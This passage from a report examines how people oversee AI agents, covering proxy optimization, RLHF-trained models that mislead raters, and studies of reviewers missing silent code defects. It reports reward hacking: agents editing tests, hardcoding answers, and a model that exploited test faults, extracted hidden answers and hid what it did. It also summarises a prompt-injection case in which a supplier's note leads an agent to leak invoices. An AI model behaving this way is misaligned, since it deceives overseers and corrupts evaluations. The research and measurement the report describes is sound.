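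The theorem describes what happens if optimization continues indefinitely. It does not show that any actual agent has passed the turning point, and an agent too weak to get beyond a = 4 would be purely helpful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where the turning point is. We know it is at 5 in the example because we wrote down the formula for value. A supervisor who could do that for real work would just give the agent the formula. The paper concludes that developers need to limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. That conclusion depends on the unproven judgment that the harmful case is plausibly the default.

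### Why frequent correction helps

An incomplete measure does much less harm if the supervisor keeps changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person can give the agent a new reward or switch it off at regular intervals. The person should reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in value from putting a little more of the resource into them. In the example, the sensitivity of a is 1/a and that of b is 1/b. These start at 1 and 0.11, so the person should reward a. At a = 5 they are equal, and moving resources either way would gain nothing more.

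Suppose the agent moves one unit between visits. By the fourth visit it has reached a = 5, and the supervisor switches it off with the value at its maximum of 3.22. Now suppose the agent moves six units between visits. By the first visit a has gone from 1 to 7, so the supervisor starts rewarding b. By the second visit b has gone from 3 to 9, which puts a back at 1. The value will alternate between 3.04 and 2.20 for as long as this continues. If the agent moves 8.9 units between visits, the value is already −0.01 at the first visit.

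Similarly, in the general case, every step is an improvement if the supervisor always rewards the most sensitive attributes and the agent changes the world slowly enough compared with the time between visits. This continues until an attribute left out of the reward is as sensitive as those in it.

The proof requires the agent to be efficient, meaning that it reduces b only to increase a. An agent that might wreck b for almost no gain in a is too dangerous to run, so the paper's best strategy is to switch it off immediately. The proof also makes the strong assumption that the supervisor sees every attribute at every visit, including those outside the reward. A developer who looks at the test results every ten minutes visits often enough but learns nothing about security from them. Because the agent's speed matters as much as the time between visits, a developer who switches to a faster agent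 has to check more often to keep the same level of protection.

### Training on what raters approve

People who review an agent's whole output can notice things that no single metric measures. But their approval is also a measure, and developers train AI on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the original model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

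*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes it more correct or only more convincing. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle.

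For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. One imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. For the puzzles, there were too few human ratings of programs to do the same, so the researchers watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each puzzle. This reward agreed with human ratings almost as well as the ratings agreed with each other.

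Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more money for correct judgments. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

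| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments in error, before → after | False approvals, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, imitated judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The readers chose between two answers, and after one kind of training they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

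The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model was better at supporting wrong answers. It invented authoritative-sounding statistics and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the students wrote. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

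Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from training itself.

The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more of the mistakes. Wen and colleagues also did not test having people rate particular aspects of an output instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Still, it is not unusual for a supervisor to spend three minutes on each piece of an agent's work, and such a supervisor could easily mistake the effects of this sort of training for progress.

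### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

Developers increasingly train models on programming tasks with rewards that a computer can check, such as passing a set of tests. This removes the human rater, whom a model might mislead, but the model might still exploit flaws in the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers training models this way have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a solution nobody intended.

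Reward hacking was already easy to find in 2025. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that in some tasks where models could see the scoring program, the evaluation nonprofit METR caught them gaming it on every attempt. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems and easy ways to cheat, such as editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. They then looked for cheating using extra tests the agents had not seen, a check for edited files, and another AI model that judged the solution. The AI judge worked very well in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. This is somewhat surprising, because hidden tests might be expected to expose any program that only stores the answers to the visible tests.

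*Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers longer tasks in which an agent uses several tools in turn and could skip a verification step or tamper with the functions that evaluate it. Among 13 leading models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

Benchmarks are often easy to exploit. Researchers at Berkeley built an agent to look for loopholes in eight well-known tests of AI agents. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. This agent was designed to cheat, so its scores show what the benchmarks would let through, not what ordinary agents do. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, points out that leading models also start reward hacking spontaneously.

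Cheating by one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made its test results nearly meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

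Counting every case of cheating as a failure is too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting them all as successes is too generous. The model's true ability presumably lies somewhere in between. A supervisor who sees only the passing tests, however, sees the higher score.

OpenAI had itself noticed the cheating through internal monitoring and told METR about it. METR found this reassuring, because misbehavior that obvious suggests that people would also catch something worse. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of it, since such a model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which is worth remembering when reading the reassuring part.)

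Some newer models do show much less. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
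| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The rates vary so widely that reward hacking can't be an unavoidable result of how everyone now trains models. The table can't be read as a decline over time, because METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on different tasks and by different rules. The rates also depend on how much of the cheating Gray Swan could detect, so METR's worry about models that seem to behave well applies here too. Even an agent that cheated on only 0.8% of 1,000 tasks would give its supervisor eight meaningless passing results, although nobody knows whether the rate in ordinary work is similar to the rate in these scenarios.

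### The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

An agent can also write code that passes its tests without cheating but still isn't good enough to use. METR has twice compared automated scores with human judgments of the same code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored the results with tests from the people who had originally done the work. The agent could not see these tests, so it could not tailor its code to them. It passed them on 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions as if deciding whether to add them to the project, and found none ready.

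Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time it had originally taken people to do the tasks from scratch. So the agent's work was useful, but much less finished than the test results suggested.

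These were large, mature projects with strict standards. The reviewers also did not run the projects, and may have been harsher or more lenient than the people who do.

METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 code changes by five AI models. All the changes were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores agents with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, or which model. METR also included 47 human changes that the projects had accepted long ago, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

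Maintainers accepted 68% of the changes that they or their colleagues had once approved, so part of any gap between the tests and the maintainers is disagreement among people. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

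Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. METR made the review more lenient in one way by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing submissions in the earlier study had. But the maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they would normally use.

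METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the comparison, had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

METR does not claim that agents can't write code to a maintainer's standard. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. There is also no good evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that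 were the best available at their release.

The comparison also doesn't show whether training on tests caused the gap. The maintainers cared about readable code and the tests did not check for it, so the situation closely resembles the one with a and b. In the 2025 update, METR suggested that training with automatic scoring might mainly make models better at things that are easy to score. To find out, researchers would have to train similar models on different rewards and show the results to maintainers, much as Wen and colleagues did with their raters.

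A test can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a real code change often check for that particular change and may reject a different solution that works just as well. Buntz reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. Overly strict tests seem to have mattered little in METR's comparison. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected something acceptable, though METR had not picked these at random.

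All five models in that comparison are now more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. Newer evidence still suggests a difference between work that a computer can check and work that it can't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November 2026, included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

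OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share completed doubled from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates in October varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

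By comparison, METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean that in June the model could complete half of 11-hour tasks. Four months later, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of much shorter tasks. Real research tasks probably have vaguer instructions and messier environments than METR's, so we can't attribute the whole difference to scoring. But anyone planning to leave an agent alone for a day because of its time horizon should first try it on a few hours of their own work.

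## How people check the work of coding agents

Trying an agent on a few hours of real work is useful only if the person can tell when the result is wrong. In a recent experiment, though, people missed most of the errors that the visible checks did not reveal, and they were usually confident about the code they handed in.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. Each task was to write one function that a gym might need, such as one that calculates what members owe. A brief listed all the requirements. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. Before they could submit a function, it had to pass a set of ready-made checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks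 covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious error that failed the checks and a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did the other three. One person did nothing on their final silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these (39%).

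In the billing task, the function had to work out each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds too. With some made-up amounts, three possible tests would have given these results:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---:|---:|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
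| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

To find this error, participants had to either notice it in the code or test a refund and realize that the total should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible, because a program could easily mishandle one, but it would not have exposed this error. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily have exposed it either.

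Even so, billing turned out to be the easiest of the six tasks.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Timetable | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
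| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The success rate ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The error in the timetable task was a single extra character, which turned "less than" into "less than or equal to". Only one person in 12 fixed it, yet the group was about as confident as the others.

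### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases got. In 65 of them, participants did something beyond accepting the passing checks, such as running the code on another example.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---:|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a particular risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
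| A result that exposed the defect, which the participant did not recognize | 5 |
| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed after a relevant check | 26 |
| Defect fixed in another way | 2 |

Participants checked a particular risk in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognized it in 30, and fixed it in 26. There were two other fixes, for a total of 28.

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants did not check any particular requirement. They judged only whether the code seemed to work, and accepted it once an example ran. One said they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the required checks had passed. Another mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, leaving the agent to decide what might go wrong. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example did not test capital letters, tried some, and found that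 the code failed.

In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. More tests would not have helped these participants much. They needed to work out the right answer before looking at the agent's, or to get it from someone else.

These counts are approximate because the researchers had to infer what people were checking from their messages and test code. Two researchers independently classified a sample and agreed on 75% of it. Reclassifying a few cases would not change the main result that far more people checked something than checked the right thing.

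### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they failed (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so asking how sure they were would have helped a manager very little in judging whether the defect was fixed.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they succeeded. These ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally rated their checking highly showed no clear sign of checking more than others.

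Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. The slower tasks also did not have higher success rates. The timetable task took longer than the billing task but had one success, compared with nine for billing.

People can also spend longer on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Some of the code was labelled as AI-written, though people had written all of it. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer on complex code when it had the label, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read in no more detail. The study did not measure whether they found more errors.

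In the gym experiment, neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure. Cockpit researchers can learn a lot by recording whether a pilot looked at the altimeter. Knowing that someone looked at a faulty line of code is much less informative, because the line may have seemed reasonable to them.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

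### What people learned from failure

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but the checks were better in the second. The share of cases in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%, and in the second round they understood the evidence almost every time they produced it.

By then, the participants had seen their first three results. One had failed a task they thought they had done well, and suspected "a trap" in the remaining tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning that the experiment contained hidden errors. Developers don't get this early warning when their silent defects surface months later, if at all.

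A visible failure might also make people more careful. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment described finding that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which reminded them to verify things. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

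The results don't clearly show that one success is enough to make people careless again. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the round's visible failure. If the failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9% after an intervening task. The 50% rate without an intervening task is not much above 39%, so most of the contrast comes from the 9% rate, which is based on six people. The researchers still found a difference after allowing for task difficulty, but they consider the evidence only suggestive.

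### Reviewing tests instead of code

A developer who can't read all the code could review something shorter, such as an assertion, which is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge AI-written assertions, each about a short function that worked correctly. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

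The largest difference was for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. One assertion wrongly kept the repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required two 1s instead of one. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

About half the assertions in this experiment were incorrect, but errors would usually be rarer at work. If 100 of every 1,000 assertions were incorrect and reviewers performed as they did here, they would approve 51 of the incorrect assertions and 665 of the 900 correct ones, rejecting the other 235. About 7% of the approved assertions would be incorrect, compared with 10% before review. In practice, reviewers who expect few errors would probably reject fewer assertions, both correct and incorrect.

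Plain-English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This matters because agents usually supply a fluent summary of their work, which may leave out what the reviewer needs to know.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked another ten programmers to think aloud. When these programmers tried a counterexample on an assertion they judged to be wrong, they usually already suspected it was wrong. They had little reason to try one when an assertion looked right. Similarly, many people in the gym experiment ran tests but did not think of a way the code might fail.

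The assertions came from OpenAI models that are now several years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. Unlike in the gym experiment, neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted who judged well, so it remains unclear how much expertise helps.

Agents now often write the tests as well as the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the tests are then no longer independent evidence. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests in 33,596 code changes by agents, cites experiments in which AI-written assertions frequently recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. Such a test for the faulty billing function would check that a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund still owes $40, and the code would pass.

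*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests by four methods and found them about equally good, although its main set of AI-written tests came from a single tool. A test that records how the code behaves today can catch a later change to that behavior, which is much of what developers want from tests, but it can't show that the behavior was right.

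### Requirements that nobody mentioned

Participants in the gym experiment were given all the requirements. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a requirement is left unstated. They interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them program with an AI tool. The instructions did not mention security, but the work called for it. Developers could, for example, choose to write the part of a website that lets users update their profiles.

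None of the developers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although they had just been discussing it. Only two developers caught a security problem the instructions had not pointed out. One saw that the code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the developer had not considered. Asking an agent to check its own work can evidently help, at least when the person names the quality that might be missing.

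Most of the developers judged the code by whether it did what the instructions said, even though they knew about security. The interviews may have made them think about security more than usual, but they also knew that no customer would ever use the code. One developer who was satisfied with the result said they would not have been satisfied in a real job. The sample is small, but the finding fits the experiment in which radiologists missed a breast mass while searching for lung nodules.

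People also make superficial repairs without AI. In a pilot study reported in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), eight PhD students repaired security flaws in programs, sometimes with an AI assistant and sometimes without. Hidden tests then checked whether the flaws were gone. Two of the 16 repairs made without AI left the program working but still insecure, compared with none of the 16 made with AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, and a study with 60 is planned, but we can't assume that a person working alone would have avoided these mistakes.

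### What developers do at work

Reviewing finished code is only part of a supervisor's job. From interviews with 17 people, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of supervision, each with its own difficulties.

| Form of oversight | Examples | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control, before giving the agent a task | Listing things the agent must never delete; maintaining a file of standing instructions | Developers know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control over it |
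| Co-planning, before the agent starts work | Drafting a plan with the agent; splitting the task into small pieces; writing the crucial lines of code | Developers can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | Glancing at the agent's log; noticing that it is taking unusually long | The agent's account of its work may be wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
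| Post hoc review | Reading the changes; running tests; asking another AI to judge the code | Developers did not write the code, and each correction means another review |

The division partly reflects the interviews, which asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. It still helps show what the gym experiment left out, because participants in that experiment saw the agent's errors only after the agent had made them. A developer who plans the work in small pieces may prevent some errors and will probably find the code easier to check. One interviewee gave agents tasks so narrow that each function had a specified input and output, which left the agents few decisions to get wrong.

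The interviewees were also experienced. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week. But most worked for one large company and delegated small tasks, and the cost of running agents hardly mattered to them.

### Four shortcuts

When these developers reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts. The experiments suggest where each of them is likely to fail.

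Some developers treated a good plan as evidence of good code. Nobody has directly tested whether it is, but many silent defects are too small to appear in a plan. For example, a plan that says "Merge overlapping classes in the same room" describes both the correct timetable function and the faulty one.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the work was correct. In the gym experiment, participants who relied only on the required checks failed every time, because the researchers had designed the defects to pass those checks. The experiment therefore can't show how often real tests miss errors, but METR's comparison with project maintainers suggests that such misses are not rare.

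Another shortcut was to skim the agent's code, summaries and explanations for anything odd. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites studies that disagree about whether this works. Looking over data by eye was a useful check in some cases and made people overconfident about wrong results in others. In one of these studies, 22 professional analysts first checked what the AI had done, and didn't ask whether the results made sense until something looked wrong. Skimming can catch a missing file or a nonsensical number, but most silent defects look normal.

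Finally, developers trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month before, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Such trust is probably the riskiest of the four. The beginners in the gym experiment fixed the smallest share of the silent defects, but they were not correspondingly less confident. One interviewee tried to compensate by giving two agents the same request and trusting an answer more if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can misread a vague request in the same way.

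### Whether the shortcuts are necessary

Dhanorkar and colleagues initially disagreed about the shortcuts, which one researcher saw as risky and another as a way of coping. After going back to the interviews, they settled on calling the shortcuts imperfect but necessary, given how much agents produce.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 since the arrival of coding agents. Using AI to help read the code does not remove the burden of checking it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), such help increased people's workload whatever the size of the code, apparently because they had to check the AI's account of the code as well as understand the code itself.

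But volume can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the gym experiment had only one function at a time to check, yet in most of the cases they failed, they didn't check anything specific. For some this was deliberate, including one who said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. In the earlier interviews, another person admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. However, people don't always take shortcuts when they could read the code. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of the 16 participants who had delegated the programming to AI went through the result by hand.

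Skipping a check can be reasonable even when there is time for it. Suppose that five more minutes on each task would catch every silent defect, and that one task in 50 has such a defect. Catching each defect would take 250 minutes of checking on average. That time would be well spent on a billing system, but not on a demo the developer will soon throw away. Defending skipped checks as "necessary" is therefore too broad, because the same shortcut can be sensible for one piece of code and reckless for another.

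Some developers check code more closely when mistakes would matter more. One interviewee approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But Bappy and colleagues found that participants trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. The AI tool didn't indicate which code was riskier, so the developers had to notice this themselves.

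Shortcuts can also make later checks harder, because people who don't read the code don't learn how it works. Researchers have seldom measured this. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that none of 95 earlier experiments on understanding code had tested people on code they had written themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent's users did worse on questions about what was in their code and what it was for. They did better at extending the code afterward without the agent, but their first versions had also worked better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that. The agent's users understood more when it had written simpler code, which suggests that a supervisor who expects to review an agent's work again should ask it to keep the code simple.

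## Approving single steps and losing track of the whole task

A supervisor can make the agent ask before each action instead of checking only the finished work. The supervisor then sees every step but can still fail to notice where the steps are leading.

### Five reasonable approvals

Suppose a museum wants to know why its members leave. The membership manager asks an AI agent to survey the 1,000 people who did not renew last year, and the agent requests approval as it goes.

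| The agent's request | Why the manager approves | People remaining |
|---|---|---:|
| Drop people without a working email address | The agent can't write to them | 800 |
| Drop people who asked for no more mail | The museum should respect that | 560 |
| Drop people who never visited | They know little about the museum | 400 |
| Send the survey and close it after a week | The board meets soon | 100 |
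| Drop unfinished replies | Gaps would complicate the figures | 60 |

The agent reports that most people left because they moved away, and the board concludes that nothing is wrong. But the people most annoyed with the museum were probably the most likely to refuse further mail, and those who never visited may have had the best reasons not to renew. The manager could defend each of the five approvals, but never considered whether the remaining 60 people could answer the museum's question.

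### The gap between goal, plan and execution

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. The museum's goal was to learn why members leave, and a survey was a sensible plan, but the agent went wrong in the execution when it decided whom to exclude.

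An approval prompt usually shows one action, so the manager has to remember the goal and work out how each action affects it.

Users also leave most of the decisions that come up in these prompts to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model classified the sessions and found that users made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes to more than 100.

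### Fruit flies in a computational biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed.

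The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. Approving each step would probably not have exposed it, because a request to run an analysis script looks the same no matter which flies the script uses.

This kind of after-the-fact audit can reveal that a good number came from a bad method, but it comes too late to prevent any harm, and the records can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

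A supervisor who watches an agent live can catch a mistake before later steps build on it, but only if they know what to look for. The lead researcher had a good test for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so plots of their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

But the plot can't reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks normal. The team also examined its agents' work only after each run, so the example shows what a useful warning sign looks like but not whether a busy supervisor would spot it in time.

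Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team argued over how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small trial the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

The researchers also worried that a maximal prompt would give away the solution they were testing for, which isn't a concern for an ordinary user. Telling the agent to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the shortcut, but the user would have to foresee the mistake, and spelling out every detail takes away much of the benefit of delegating. Passi and Singh give no failure rates, so we can't tell from their cases how common such mistakes are.

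### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people approve a harmless-looking step that completes something they were supposed to prevent. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

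Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. A third of the violations were visible in the action itself, and the rest depended on earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
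| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People did better when they could see the instructions and the earlier steps, but they took more than twice as long and still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. Adding a statement of the combined effect may have helped further, though the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Adding it made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of these with or without it.

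These volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. At work, nearly all requests are safe, and people come to expect that.

### Approval fatigue

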